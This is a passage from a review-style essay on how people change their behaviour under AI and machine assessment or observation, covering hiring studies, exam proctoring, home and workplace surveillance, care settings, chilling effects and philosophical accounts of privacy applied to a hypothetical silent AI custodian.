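The effect appeared every time but was small, equivalent to a Cohen's d of roughly 0.1 to 0.3. It shrank but did not disappear when a human made the final decision.

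The evidence from real job applications is weaker. The researchers advertised work as an event planner on the freelancing website Upwork, with one version of the advert naming an AI assessor and the other a human. The 278 applicants rated themselves from 1 (strongly intuitive) to 7 (strongly analytical), and averaged 4.41 for the AI and 4.02 for the human (d = 0.25, 95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.49). The researchers invited freelancers in alternating batches and could not guarantee random assignment. In the question, they also asked applicants to describe themselves so as to "convince" the assessor, which encouraged them to tailor their answers.

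A separate survey covered 1,421 people who had just completed a recruitment company's game-based assessment. The company had not said who or what assessed them. The more they suspected that it was an algorithm, the more they said they had adjusted their behaviour, though the correlation was only 0.12.

### What people think an AI rewards

Goergen and colleagues attribute the effect to a belief that AI gives most weight to analytical qualities. In the college experiment, people held this belief much more strongly about the AI than about the human assessor (5.79 compared with 4.19 out of 7). The two writing exercises in the table tested whether changing the belief would change the behaviour. People who questioned their expectations of the algorithm described themselves much as they would to a person. When people wrote about why it might focus on emotion and intuition, they ranked analytical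 attributes slightly lower than people assessed by a human did.

The reversal is hard to interpret. In a preliminary test, the second exercise only lowered people's beliefs about the algorithm to the level of their beliefs about a person (5.05 and 5.01), which should have produced equal rankings, not a reversal. Participants who had just written about intuition may have still had it on their minds or taken the exercise as a hint. Many people also gave up when they saw that they had to write something, and 144 dropped out of that group, compared with just over 30 from each of the others. The belief is still the best explanation for the main effect, but the exercises probably did more than change it.

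If the belief causes the effect, the effect should weaken as people get used to chatbots that discuss feelings. A sample of 1,166 people chosen to represent the US population showed little sign of this. The effect did not vary reliably with how familiar people were with AI or how much they knew about it, and it was stronger among younger people.

Another experiment included people who described themselves without any mention of an assessment. They rated their approach 5.42 out of 7 for being analytical, compared with 5.60 for people assessed by a human and 5.85 for people assessed by an AI. On this trait, human assessment moved people in the same direction as AI assessment, but less than half as far.

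AI assessment may have a more distinctive influence on other traits. In exploratory analyses, people assessed by AI also presented themselves as less creative, less willing to take risks, less attentive to ethical and social considerations and less ready to invest effort than people assessed by a human. Applicants might hide their creativity if they think of a machine as rigid, but they are unlikely to expect it to reward laziness. Perhaps they saw no point in advertising qualities that they thought an AI would not detect.

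These shifts could change who gets a job. The researchers calculated that if an employer accepted only people who scored above 6 on the analytical scale, 27% of participants would get in under AI assessment but not under human assessment. Some of that 27% is probably noise, because people close to the cut-off can cross it between one survey and the next, even with the same assessor.

Harvard Business Review's *How AI Assessment Tools Affect Job Candidates' Behavior* (2025), a summary of the work, adds that candidates may come to look more alike. A higher average doesn't establish that, because candidates would differ as much as before if everyone moved up by the same amount. But averages are already near 6 on a scale that stops at 7, so many applicants have little room to move up and would bunch together at the top.

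### Writing captions for ChatGPT

People also change their work when they know an AI will grade it. For *When an AI Judges Your Work*, Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026) paid 208 Americans to write captions for 20 photographs of everyday scenes. The researchers told a randomly chosen half that ChatGPT would grade the captions and the other half that a graduate student would. Both groups knew that the captions had to be interesting, effortful and accurate, and that each caption in the top 30% for its photograph would earn an extra dollar. In fact, ChatGPT and three graduate students graded every caption, so the researchers could compare the two groups on the same scales.

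| Average per caption | Expected ChatGPT | Expected a person |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 251 characters | 229 characters |
| Time | 85 seconds | 94 seconds |
| Captions with pasted text | 20.1% | 10.4% |
| Grade from ChatGPT (out of 9) | 6.05 | 6.32 |
| Grade from the students (out of 9) | 5.07 | 4.97 |

People who wrote for ChatGPT produced more text in less time. It is unclear whether they put in less effort, because the difference in time disappeared once the researchers separated pasted captions from the rest. The researchers used pasting as their main sign that someone had used outside help, such as a chatbot. People pasted twice as often for ChatGPT, which fits the coin-toss experiment, in which people lied more to a machine. But this result depends on a few individuals. Twenty-six people pasted in 18 or more of the 20 rounds, and they account for roughly three-quarters of the pasted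 captions. If slightly more of them were assigned to the ChatGPT group by chance, that would explain much of the gap.

The students graded the ChatGPT group's captions 0.10 points higher than the other group's, while ChatGPT graded them 0.27 points lower. Almog and colleagues resolve this disagreement by comparing captions of the same length. An extra 100 characters raised grades from the students by about 1 point and grades from ChatGPT by about 0.5. The ChatGPT group's captions were 22 characters longer, which was worth about 0.22 points from the students and 0.11 from ChatGPT. After adjusting for length, the group scored lower with both graders, by 0.12 points with the students and 0.38 with ChatGPT. The researchers therefore conclude that people wrote worse captions for the AI.

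Adjusting for length has a weakness, because the choice of assessor itself affected length. A caption of 240 characters is short for someone writing for ChatGPT but long for someone writing for a person. Comparing captions of the same length may therefore compare the less diligent members of the ChatGPT group with the more diligent members of the other. An employer also receives the whole caption, whatever its length, and the students' grades were no lower for captions written for ChatGPT.

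The researchers assigned the assessor, so the main experiment does not show which one people would choose. In a pilot, they asked people how much they would pay for the assessor they preferred, and the results for quality were similar whichever assessor people preferred.

One possible reason people do better work for a human assessor is that they care more about a person's approval. Participants rated how happy a high score would make them, apart from the money, at 4.41 out of 5 with a human assessor and 4.09 with a machine. Evaluation apprehension, the fear of being judged badly, might also improve their work, since people who want someone's good opinion usually fear losing it.

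### Keeping still for exam software

Students meet machine assessors in online exams that use webcams to detect cheating. Sometimes a person watches live, but in automated proctoring, software analyses the video and the student's use of the computer, then flags anything suspicious for a person to review. *Video Surveillance of Online Exam Proctoring* (Woldeab and Brothen, 2021) describes one such product, Proctorio, and cites a newspaper report that it flags "abnormal" head movements, wandering eyes, scrolling, clicking and typing.

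Students try to avoid such flags by suppressing ordinary movements. For *Surveillance and Disability in Online Proctored Exams*, Kwapisz, Ackerman and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 students with disabilities. One student, who bites her nails, put up a sign to remind herself to keep her hands out of her mouth. Another, who leans towards the screen to see it, kept telling herself to stay still. Her exam had once ended halfway through because she had too many flags. A third was afraid to close her eyes and think. Seven of the 16 said that anxiety or the effort of controlling their behaviour made it harder to concentrate on the exam.

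Students without disabilities may do the same. A candidate quoted in *Remote versus on-site proctored exam* had to keep remembering not to look up or to the side instead of thinking about the questions. This resembles the divided attention that may explain some audience effects, except that the student is distracted by monitoring their own movements.

These accounts show that the problem exists, but not how common it is. In *Examining the Examiners* (2021), a survey of students, 12% said monitoring had distracted them or caused stress that harmed their performance. *Medical Students' Perspectives on Online Proctoring During Remote Digital Progress Test* found that students were generally not negative about online proctoring. Some fears were about human observers, as when two students whom Kwapisz and colleagues interviewed worried that proctors would gossip about them.

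Proctorio also calculates an "abnormalities score" from how often a student did something differently from the average test-taker. This rewards being typical, so when some students learn to keep still, others could come under pressure to do the same. Suppose students look away from the screen ten times on average, and one of them looks away 15 times because that is how she thinks. She is five above the average. If the others train themselves to look away only four times, she is 11 above it without having changed.

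### Anxiety and exam scores

The best evidence that proctoring makes students anxious comes from *The fear of big brother* (2022), which surveyed 1,760 students in 105 courses at a Dutch university. They reported more test anxiety when an exam was proctored, but proctoring did not affect their performance or their temptation to cheat.

Woldeab and Brothen found a similar split among 237 American students who took their exams through Proctorio. Worry about wrongful flags had almost no correlation with exam scores. Students who were more anxious about proctored exams tended to score lower (correlations of −0.15 to −0.24), but the link with the final exam was no longer reliable after adjusting for general test anxiety. The most anxious students would probably have struggled in any exam. But students completed the questionnaire on general test anxiety after a semester of proctored exams, so their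 answers may have reflected some anxiety caused by proctoring. Everyone in the study was proctored, so it can't show how proctoring affected their scores.

Studies usually find that people score lower on proctored exams than on unproctored ones. *Effects of Proctoring on Online Intelligence Measurement* describes a meta-analysis of 49 studies in which people scored higher without a proctor (d = 0.20). The obvious explanation is that some of them cheated. In *Watching you watching me*, McClure Brenchley, Merges and Sabourin (2026) suggest that anxiety also contributes. They compared 112 students in proctored and unproctored sections of three online courses. Proctored students scored lower even when the exam was open-book, and test anxiety accounted for part of the difference. The study was presented as a conference poster, and other differences between the sections may have affected the scores.

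Human proctors have at least as strong an effect. Sarmiento Barbieri, Chiang and Vázquez (2024), in *Do Human Proctors and Anxiety Affect Exam Scores in Open-book Online Exams?*, randomly chose which of three exams each student would take in a classroom with a human proctor. The 567 students in the analysis scored 7.8% lower with the proctor, and very anxious students lost the most. Preventing cheating should hurt anxious students more than others only if they cheat more, so anxiety probably explains some of the drop. But the proctored students also had to leave home for a classroom, which may have made them nervous too.

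Sarmiento Barbieri and colleagues also report that in an earlier project, *Can we stay one step ahead of cheaters?*, human proctors lowered scores more than a remote proctoring tool did. That project ran one experiment in a face-to-face class and the other in an online class, so differences between the classes may explain the result.

### From a guess to a record

The same process can explain the analytical job applicants and the motionless students. Suppose the man who sings in his kitchen applies to be a hotel night porter and is told that an AI will assess his written application. He knows nothing about the program but assumes that computers favour logic, so he writes that he is methodical and leaves out his talent for calming angry guests. A manager who later reads the application may put him in charge of stocktaking instead of the front desk. If the hotel then trains new software on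 the applications of people it hired, the software may learn that good porters call themselves methodical, partly because he assumed that computers favour logic.

He would also have tailored his application for a human manager. Goergen and colleagues note that people do this whenever they think they know what an assessor is looking at and what will please. But in a conversation, he could have corrected a bad guess by switching to the angry guests if the manager looked bored by his filing system. He couldn't do that with a program that gives no reaction. Students in proctored exams try to get around this by explaining themselves aloud to the camera, in case somebody is listening. One student needed to change a wet diaper but could find no way to tell the proctor, and finished the exam wearing it.

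Applicants also know that one manager may like charm and another punctuality, so they adjust their behaviour differently depending on whom they are trying to please. If most people have the same idea of what an AI assessor scores highly, they will all adjust in the same direction, even when the programs that assess them have little in common.

People can guess wrongly about human assessors too. Almog and colleagues suspect that participants kept their captions short for the graduate students because they expected people to prefer concise writing. But the students rewarded length about twice as strongly as ChatGPT did.

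People may not adjust at all if they don't know what a machine assessor looks for. In Tabach's *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026), 21 people wrote opinion pieces with a chatbot's help, and some read a warning that an AI detection tool would analyse the result. The warning did not explain what such a tool looks for. Both groups submitted text written almost entirely by the chatbot, and their styles did not measurably differ. The experiment was too small to rule out an effect, and nobody faced a penalty for being caught.

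### Whether the change lasts

The porter might eventually believe his application. The psychologist Daryl Bem argued that people learn what they are like partly by observing their own behaviour, much as they learn about others. Someone who has described himself as methodical in 30 applications, and perhaps behaved more methodically to match, has a lot of evidence that he is methodical.

No study described here shows that assessment by an AI lastingly changes how people see themselves. The closest test suggests that people change back easily. In the experiment that included people with no assessment, Goergen and colleagues surveyed participants again at least four days later and randomly assigned them an assessor again. Those who moved from an AI to a human described themselves as less analytical than before, and those who moved the other way as more analytical. People seemed to be adapting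 to whichever assessor they had. But filling in one questionnaire for an imaginary job is a weak test of what years of assessment would do.

There is some evidence that behaviour adopted for a machine can become a habit. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024) had people respond to proposals for splitting money. Those who thought their decisions would train an AI chose differently, and the change persisted. However, they were trying to teach the AI, and it was not assessing them, so they had no reason to impress it. A direct test would follow job seekers through months of assessment by either AI or people, then ask them to describe themselves anonymously, with nothing to gain.

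People might try to guess an artificial custodian's preferences even though it would have no scores to give out. A man who suspected that it preferred quiet evenings might sing less, and it would say nothing to correct him. The participants who changed back did so when they got a different assessor, but he would always have the same one.

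## Constant observation in homes, care and confinement

Most people in the experiments described so far spent an hour or less with an observer, and monitored employees could go home after work. A few studies have observed people for much longer, in places where they undress, argue and sleep. Most of these studies are small, and in nearly all of them other people could see what the machines recorded.

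### A year with cameras at home

The Helsinki Privacy Experiment comes closest to testing life with a permanent machine observer. *Long-term effects of ubiquitous surveillance in the home* (Oulasvirta et al., 2012) reports its results after six months. The researchers put video cameras with microphones in the homes of ten volunteer households. They also logged how the residents used their computers, wireless network, smartphones, televisions, DVDs and shop loyalty cards.

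Twelve people took part. According to CNN, seven were men and five were women, most were in their twenties, and half were students. They filled in questionnaires about stress every month. The researchers also interviewed them at six and twelve months, according to Aalto University's press release *Study exposes the negative effects of increasing computerized surveillance* (2012).

On a standardised scale, the surveillance did not cause mental health problems as severe as depression or alcoholism. But all except one participant found it a source of annoyance, concern, anxiety or even anger. A scale designed to detect illness can miss these feelings. The experiment also had no unwatched households for comparison, so normal changes in stress over the year, from things like exams and the dark Finnish winter, could have hidden a modest rise caused by the surveillance.

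Participants particularly disliked being recorded naked or having sex, and they missed being able to be alone at home. To the researchers' surprise, the computer logging bothered them as much as the cameras did. Logging software has no face or voice, so this suggests that people can feel watched without anything like a pair of eyes. Participants minded the logging because they did so much of their socializing on their computers, and the software could connect their conversations to them.

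The system stored and transmitted the recordings for research, so people had access to them even when nobody was looking. Participants most feared that the videos would become public, perhaps after someone had edited them to give a false impression. They said they would be unhappiest if the authorities, their friends or their employers saw private footage. A custodian that told no one would remove that fear if participants believed it would keep the footage private. It is harder to say whether it would restore their solitude, because they may have disliked the thought of a researcher watching, or disliked being recorded at all.

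### What people gave up, and who left

All but one of the participants changed their behaviour to control what the system recorded. Some hid activities from the sensors or gave up a favourite activity. Others went elsewhere, for example to internet cafés so that the software could not log their searches.

These workarounds kept the intrusion tolerable for most of them, but Antti Oulasvirta, who led the study, said they "made the home fragile". Any unexpected social event could disrupt the workarounds. Suppose a man always changes his clothes in the one corner the camera can't see. If his brother comes to stay and sleeps in that corner, the man has to change in front of either his brother or the camera.

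Participants' concerns levelled off after about three months, and 10 of the 12 eventually said they were used to the lack of privacy. One household left at six months because the intrusion had become unbearable. All 12 participants had answered an internet advertisement for volunteers, which people who hate being watched were unlikely to do. Even in a random sample, 10 out of 12 would be compatible with anything from about 55% to 95% of people getting used to it.

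Oulasvirta told CNN that people can ask a neighbour or a partner to stop watching them, or can close the blinds, but often can't do either with technology. That was true of the equipment in Helsinki, but it need not be true of a custodian that understands speech. If the man could get it to ignore the bedroom until morning by asking, he would have more control than the Helsinki participants had. But the custodian would then no longer meet the original definition, which requires it to observe him at all times.

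People also seem to worry less about surveillance when they know who is watching and why, as Oulasvirta and his colleagues found in an online experiment with 1,897 people (*Transparency of Intentions Decreases Privacy Concerns in Ubiquitous Surveillance*, 2014). The experiment measured people's concern about privacy, not how they coped with months of surveillance, so it doesn't show that an explanation would have made the cameras in the bedroom easier to live with.

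### Curtains in a phone factory

The participants in Helsinki had to create their own privacy, whereas the Chinese phone-factory workers mentioned earlier got some when curtains went up around their production lines. In *The Transparency Paradox*, Bernstein (2012) studied these workers at a plant that employed 14,000 people. Managers could see across factory floors as long as several football pitches, and believed this visibility helped them find and spread good ideas.

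To find out what workers did when managers were not looking, Bernstein placed three Chinese-born students on the production lines as ordinary employees. Only three senior managers at the plant knew who they were. The students worked shifts of up to 12 hours and slept in the factory dormitories. During breaks they went to an office on another floor to record what they had seen.

The students' new colleagues soon taught them two ways of doing each job. One task was to put bar-code stickers on small metal covers and scan them into a computer. The official method required workers to take each circuit board off its rack twice. In the workers' own method, they scanned the stickers while they were still on the roll, then stuck them on quickly with one hand. One student estimated that this was at least four times as fast. When a manager came near, everybody switched to the official method, and output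 fell.

They also hid things other than their techniques. Some stations had two workers where the rules allowed one, so before an inspection someone led the extra workers to a rest area. A whiteboard at the front of one line showed the target and actual output for each hour, and the two always matched. At 9:56, one student saw a colleague write down 240 phones for the hour from nine to ten without checking the computer.

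The workers earned a flat rate per shift, so working faster didn't raise their pay. They kept their methods to themselves partly because managers wanted data to support any proposal, and the workers had none. Bernstein's research team took the word "privacy" from a worker who said operators needed it to keep production moving.

Bernstein then ran the five-month field experiment with the curtains. Output on the hidden lines rose and stayed higher, by 10 to 15% according to his later account. The workers could still see each other, so they benefited from privacy as a group. The curtains may also have raised output by reducing distractions or making each line feel more like a team. The experiment can't fully separate these effects from the effect of being free to use forbidden methods.

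Much of what happened in the factory depended on the watchers being human. Managers could be in only one place at a time, and workers could see their coloured hats from far away, a warning that a camera system would not give. One worker said she preferred being able to spot the managers, because otherwise workers couldn't prepare.

But a machine that understood the work could also remove the reason for hiding. It could measure how much time the one-handed method saved and give the managers the data they wanted. The workers would then have to trust the managers not to raise their targets. An artificial custodian would have no official method to enforce and could not report to a manager. We can therefore infer little from the effect of the curtains about whether people would work worse in front of it.

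### Wards and cells

About 6% of the factory's line workers left every month. Goffman's *Asylums* (1961) is about people who could not leave. It draws on a year of fieldwork in the 1950s at St Elizabeths, a mental hospital in Washington, DC, with more than 7,000 patients. Goffman called the hospital a "total institution", his term for a place where people sleep, work and spend their free time under a single authority, cut off from the outside world. His other examples include prisons, barracks and monasteries.

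Patients were almost always in sight of staff or other patients. In ordinary life, a man who makes a fool of himself at work can present himself differently at home, because his family didn't see it. In the hospital, staff discussing a patient's work in the afternoon could bring up how he had behaved at breakfast. They also collected discreditable facts about his past in a file. If he protested or withdrew, they could treat that as another symptom.

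Only part of this harm came from visibility. A silent custodian would not use a patient's behavior at breakfast against him, write an unflattering file for others to read, or treat his anger as proof that he was ill. But staff also controlled small things, such as when patients could smoke or shave, and the custodian would have similar power over the people it provides for. Goffman did not measure how much each factor contributed to the harm. His account shows how they combined in one hospital, and he deliberately told it from the patients' side.

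Even there, patients found places to hide. Some used a patch of woods behind the hospital, and a few lay on the floor completely covered by a blanket. These refuges existed partly because a limited number of attendants had to watch thousands of people and sometimes chose not to notice. Software does not get tired or ignore what it detects out of kindness, so a machine observer could be worse for patients than the staff, even if it judged them less harshly.

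Machines now do some of this watching. In parts of England, mental health wards have installed infrared cameras in bedrooms, with software that measures a patient's pulse and breathing. Staff can check at night that the patient is alive without opening the door and shining a torch. Some patients have objected strongly to the cameras. Griffiths and colleagues (2024) reviewed 32 studies of this and other surveillance technology on mental health wards, including ordinary video cameras and cameras worn by staff. They found too little evidence that any of it made wards safer, and rated half the studies low quality.

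The evidence is even thinner in prisons. In 2019, Hong Kong's prison service announced trials of software that looks for fights and self-harm in video, wristbands that monitor prisoners' pulse and location, and a robot that searches faeces for hidden drugs. The robot takes over a job that is humiliating for the prisoner and unpleasant for the officer, so a prisoner might well prefer it. But these announcements describe the equipment's purpose without reporting how prisoners experience it. Because the alerts go to officers, a prisoner who wants to avoid punishment has as much reason to hide as before.

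Some people cannot escape observation in an ordinary house. *Regulation, Power, and the Compliance Paradox* (Albayaydh, Flechais and Zhao, 2026) examines smart homes in Jordan through interviews with employers, domestic workers, officials and activists, 30 from 2022 and 28 from 2025. Most domestic workers there are migrant women, who need their employer's written approval to resign or leave the country.

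Jordan passed a data protection law in 2023, but it does not make clear how it applies inside private homes. Households that had once justified their cameras as security began to justify them as legal. Workers resisted in limited ways, because they depended on the job and objecting openly was risky. In Helsinki, a household that couldn't bear the cameras left the experiment. The women working in Jordanian homes have much less freedom to leave, and the person who can see the footage also controls their wages and where they live.

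### Washing, toileting and sensors in old age

Older people who need help with washing or using the toilet have to let somebody see them naked. The limited evidence on stated preferences suggests that they would rather have this help from a person than a robot, even though people are less embarrassed by machines when they collect medicine or describe a personal problem. Smarr and colleagues (2014) asked 21 Americans aged 65 to 93 who lived independently whether they would rather have a robot or a person do various tasks. They preferred a robot for chores, moving objects and managing information, but a person for personal care such as bathing.

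This may have little to do with being watched. A robot that bathes someone has to hold a wet, frail body without dropping it, and a human carer can talk with the person while washing them. The participants also did not yet need this kind of help, and people who have been helped by a different stranger every morning for a year might answer differently. To find out whether people mind being seen by a machine less than by a person, researchers would have to separate seeing from handling. For example, a human carer could do the washing while either a camera or a second person checks for falls.

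Studies of home sensors tend to leave out the bathroom. For *Living in a Glass House*, researchers asked Americans to imagine a home with security cameras and microphones in every room except the bathroom, then asked about their private moments. Leaving it out is understandable, but older people often fall there, so a system meant to protect them might miss the most important accidents.

*Investigating Receptiveness to Sensing and Inference* was a little more realistic than an online questionnaire. Its 22 participants, from 11 households, kept stand-ins for sensors in their homes for four weeks before the researchers interviewed them about benefits and concerns. The stand-ins could remind people in the middle of dinner that something might be recording them, but they couldn't show how people feel when a real system infers something about them.

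In one trial, 13 older people lived for a year with sensors that tracked their movements, sleep, visits to the fridge and use of doors, and wore devices that monitored their health. The system emailed a nurse when someone's daily routine changed. At the end, most of the older people, their 13 family carers and the 20 nurses thought that such sensors could help people stay at home and reduce stress in the family.

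Opinions of the sensors around the home were favourable more often (76%, 95% confidence interval 61% to 87%) than opinions of the wearable ones. That interval is consistent with a percentage that pools all 46 people, only 13 of whom had lived under observation. A nurse may like a sensor because it spares her a visit. The questions were also more about usefulness than privacy, and someone can find a sensor useful and still dislike it.

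A door sensor can reveal that someone went to the toilet nine times in a night, even though it records no image and so seems less intrusive than a camera. Software or a nurse may infer that he has an infection or is becoming incontinent, and having this known may embarrass him more than being seen would. The older people in the trial accepted observation meant to bring a nurse. An artificial custodian couldn't report anything to the nurse, so it would have to do her work itself.

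### Reading that people avoid

When people think somebody may be recording what they read or say, they may avoid things that are legal. Lawyers call this a chilling effect. It is hard to study because researchers have to count things that people did not do.

In June 2013, newspapers began publishing documents from Edward Snowden, a contractor, that revealed how much internet traffic the US National Security Agency collected. Penney (2016) compared monthly traffic to 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects related to terrorism, such as al-Qaeda and car bombs, before and after the disclosures. Views fell by about 20%, and the trend in traffic changed from rising to declining.

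The timing fits a chilling effect, but the disclosures reached everyone at once, so there was no group of similar readers who hadn't heard about them. Interest in terrorism also follows the news. The bombing of the Boston Marathon in April 2013 probably sent many people to these articles shortly before the disclosures, so some of the later fall may have been a return to normal. Penney compared the articles with others on less sensitive subjects, which helps rule out a general decline in Wikipedia's traffic but not a decline in curiosity about terrorism. The long-term trend is the weakest part of the evidence, because much besides surveillance changed over the following year.

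Experiments avoid this problem by assigning people at random. Stoycheff (2016) reminded some participants that the government monitored online activity, then asked how willing they would be to comment on a Facebook post about American air strikes. Among people who thought surveillance was justified, the reminder made those with unpopular opinions less willing to speak. This is evidence of a chilling effect on some people, though they may not have acted as they said they would.

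In both cases, people had reason to fear a state that could investigate them. *How we browse* (2021) studied something closer to routine data collection, using software that logged participants' browsing for two weeks. The researchers reasoned that people would think about the logging most at the start, so any change in behaviour should fade. They therefore compared how much people browsed in the first and second weeks. In a survey afterwards, only 2 of 31 participants said they had changed their behaviour.

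That result is only partly reassuring, because the researchers had no record of how people browsed before the software was installed. Someone who avoided embarrassing sites for the whole fortnight would look the same as someone who had changed nothing. A person could also look up an illness on another device and still spend just as long online.

A custodian that told no one what it saw would remove the threat of investigation. If people believed that it would tell no one, they should feel freer to read about terrorism in front of it than on a phone that an employer or a government might inspect. They might still avoid a page about an embarrassing illness, because they would not want anyone or anything to know they had read it.

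### Getting used to it

Most participants in the Helsinki study got used to losing their privacy, which CNN interpreted as a sign that privacy "may not be so valuable after all". The researchers attribute the levelling-off to changes in the participants' behaviour. If someone stops walking around naked and does his private reading in a café, the cameras have less to record and he has less to worry about. His scores on a monthly questionnaire would then improve, even though he was still less comfortable at home and had to go out to read in private.

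People can also calm down because they have learned something, or only because nothing bad has happened yet. Meng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Security Under Compound Threats*, found both among 19 North Koreans living in hiding in China, who risk detention and forced return if the authorities find them. Some worried less as they came to understand how phones and accounts could expose them, and took more precise precautions, which the paper calls "adaptive" habituation. Others dropped precautions because time had passed without visible trouble, which it calls "erosive" habituation. The researchers interviewed each person at only one point in time, so the evidence of change depends on participants' memories.

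A period without consequences is only weak evidence that no one is watching. Suppose a man thinks there is a 50% chance that someone is monitoring his phone, and that monitoring would carry a 2% chance of arrest each month. After 30 months without an arrest, he should still put the chance of monitoring at about 35%, so he would not be much safer than before if he felt calm enough to drop his precautions.

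Others may give up. Lorrie Cranor, a computer scientist who studies how people deal with privacy, told CNN that some people decide they can do nothing and stop worrying, because they can't live with constant suspicion. They would probably tell a researcher that they had got used to being watched.

The best way to tell whether people have stopped minding observation or have rearranged their lives around it is to end it. Some of their old habits should come back if they have rearranged their lives; otherwise they should carry on as before. Bernstein's curtain experiment comes close to such a test. The factory's workers had long been used to being visible and had smooth routines for coping with it, but observation was still lowering their output, which rose once the curtains went up. However, most of the workers were young, many were recent arrivals, and a factory with inspections is a poor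 model of a home.

Nobody could run this test on a custodian that never stopped watching. Suppose the man who sings in his kitchen stops in the first month and, ten years later, says he hardly notices the custodian. He may be telling the truth. But if he has forgotten that he used to sing, neither his answer nor his contentment would show what he had lost. Only the custodian would have the recordings from the first week.

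## Whether observation without a judging mind is still a wrong

An observer might wrong people without changing how they feel or behave. *AI Technologies, Privacy, and Security* (Elliott and Soifer, 2022) discusses the philosopher Tony Doyle's "perfect voyeur", who watches someone but never uses what he learns to cause harm. If this voyeur watched the man singing in his kitchen and the man never found out, no questionnaire or cortisol test would detect an effect on the man. Many people would still say that the voyeur had wronged him. Philosophers disagree about why, and their explanations lead to different answers about whether a machine watching in the voyeur's place would also wrong him.

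### Privacy as access

In December 2005, President George W. Bush admitted that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had been monitoring communications without court orders. That month the American judge Richard Posner defended mass collection of data in a newspaper article, *Our Domestic Intelligence Crisis*. He wrote that computers first search the data for details such as names and phone numbers, so that intelligence officers never read most of it. Machine processing "cannot, as such, invade privacy", he argued, because "a computer is not a sentient being". His argument is roughly this:

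1. People lose privacy only when someone comes to know something private about them.
2. A computer that sorts data does not know anything.
3. So a computer that sorts people's data takes no privacy from them, unless a person reads the results.

*Computer Processing and the Law* (2009) quotes a US appeals court's similar remark that a computer scanning millions of emails for viruses or pornography does not invade anyone's privacy in the emails' content. The full court later vacated that opinion on other grounds. Schneier writes in *The Problem With Computer Surveillance* that the US Defense Department likewise defines data as "collected" only when a person looks at or analyses them.

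Macnish (2018), in *Government Surveillance and Why Defining Privacy Matters in a Post-Snowden World*, defends the access account without defending the surveillance. He imagines leaving his diary in a café and coming back half an hour later to find it on a stranger's table. What he has lost depends on what she did with it:

| | She does not blackmail him | She blackmails him |
|---|---|---|
| She left the diary shut | He loses nothing | He loses security but not privacy |
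| She read the diary | He loses privacy but not security | He loses both |

A stranger who has read nothing can still blackmail the diary's owner by pretending that she has. Macnish thinks this would be worse for him than if she had read the diary and done nothing more. Even before she says anything, she is in a position to benefit from the diary while he is harmed, and since he can't tell whether she has read it, it is prudent for him to act as if she had. If a government holds the records, people may stop demonstrating or speaking out for the same reason. Macnish agrees with the intelligence agencies about what privacy is, but thinks that seizing people's data can harm them more than violating their privacy would.

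The access account has trouble with cases that seem to be intrusions even though nobody has learned anything. Schneier's *Surveillance by Algorithm* mentions that the British agency GCHQ, with help from the NSA, collected millions of webcam images from innocent Yahoo users. On the access account, users whose pictures nobody opened had lost no privacy. The philosopher Julie Inness gives the example of a woman who hides under her bed because a peeping Tom is at the window. He sees nothing of her, but Inness thinks he has violated her privacy by making her hide in a place she should control.

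Macnish replies that the peeping Tom violates a woman's private space by looking into her bedroom, and that forcing her to hide is a separate wrong. But if he can violate her privacy without learning anything about her, knowledge is not all that matters, and it is harder to explain why a camera at the same window would not violate her privacy until somebody watched the film.

### Privacy as control

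Inness and many others, including most of the writers Macnish surveys, think of privacy as a kind of control:

1. To have privacy is to be able to decide who learns private things about oneself.
2. Whoever holds a machine's records can make that decision instead.
3. So people lose privacy when someone else gets the records, even if nobody reads them.

This explains why Macnish would feel violated as soon as he saw his diary on the stranger's table. It also explains why he could show the same pages to a friend without any violation, since he would have chosen to.

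However, a person can lack control over information without losing privacy. If the stranger in the café kept the diary shut and made sure nobody else opened it, Macnish lost control of it for half an hour but kept his secrets. Davison (1997), in *Privacy and Control*, describes a man who leaves his briefcase at a friend's house. The friend phones to ask what is in it, and the man tells him. If the man had refused, the friend would have opened the briefcase. The man lacked control because he could not have kept the contents secret. Yet nobody violated his privacy, because he answered freely. Davison concludes that violations have more to do with a lack of consent than with a lack of control.

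Carissa Véliz combines the two accounts in *The Ethics of Privacy and Surveillance* (2024). She thinks losing privacy depends on access, but that the right to privacy also protects people's control over that access. On this view, a company that secretly recorded the man's singing could violate his right to privacy even if nobody ever listened. Her account fits both the diary and the webcam images better than either account alone.

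The argument is partly about words, since Macnish also thinks it can be wrong to seize records that nobody reads. But the accounts differ about an artificial custodian. Macnish objects to seizing records because the new holder might read or exploit them, and the custodian is defined so that no person could. On the control account, the man could still decide what his neighbours and employer learned about him. He could not decide what the custodian learned, but whether that matters depends on whether the custodian counts as somebody.

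### Whether software can count as somebody

Müller (2009), in *Would You Mind Being Watched by Machines?*, tried to answer Posner without settling that question:

1. Software that analyses private data either understands them or does not.
2. If it understands them, it has breached people's privacy.
3. If it does not, a person has to finish the analysis, and that person breaches their privacy.
4. So the analysis breaches people's privacy either way.

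Müller wrote when almost everyone agreed that computers understood nothing, so he relied mainly on the argument that a person still has to check the results. Dangerous people are rare, so searches for them produce many false alarms. He cites a US list of terrorism suspects with 325,000 names, which officials said represented more than 200,000 people, nearly all of them presumably innocent.

But analysts look only at the people whom the software picks out. If it searches a million people's emails and flags 200 of those people, an analyst may read their messages, but Posner could still say that the other 999,800 have lost nothing. Software can also now act without a person, so it can harm people even when no one learns anything about them. Elliott and Soifer mention people who lose a social media account or a loan because of an automated decision, and they describe Macnish's later example of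 a robot programmed to start legal action when it detects an offence.

Whether software understands what it reads matters more now that a language model can summarise a diary and explain which pages would embarrass its owner. Philosophers disagree about whether this is understanding, but it is much closer to understanding than a search for phone numbers is. Even if it is understanding, it isn't necessarily sentience, which was Posner's test, so software could pass a test of understanding and still fail his.

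Elliott and Soifer compare being seen by a neighbour's cat with being seen by its owner. Some people might feel self-conscious in front of the cat, but most would agree that only the owner threatens their privacy. The participants who imagined splitting their trousers likewise felt less watched by a cat than by an adult. Elliott and Soifer say the owner differs from the cat because she can attach a meaning to what she sees, including a reaction of her own. In 2022 they thought AI was more like the cat.

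A custodian would understand why a man was singing, as the owner would, but like the cat it would have no opinion of him. Which similarity matters depends on why Elliott and Soifer value privacy. They think people use it to influence how others see them. A man who wants to seem witty tells jokes and hides his failures, and if nobody laughs, he may learn that he isn't witty. He can't manage his image in front of somebody who already knows everything about him.

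On Elliott and Soifer's account, the custodian threatens his privacy very little, because it forms no opinion of him and he has no image to manage in front of it. But it also can't teach him what other people could by laughing or not laughing, and Elliott and Soifer think such reactions help people become autonomous. Their account therefore gives him more reason to worry about losing human company than about being seen.

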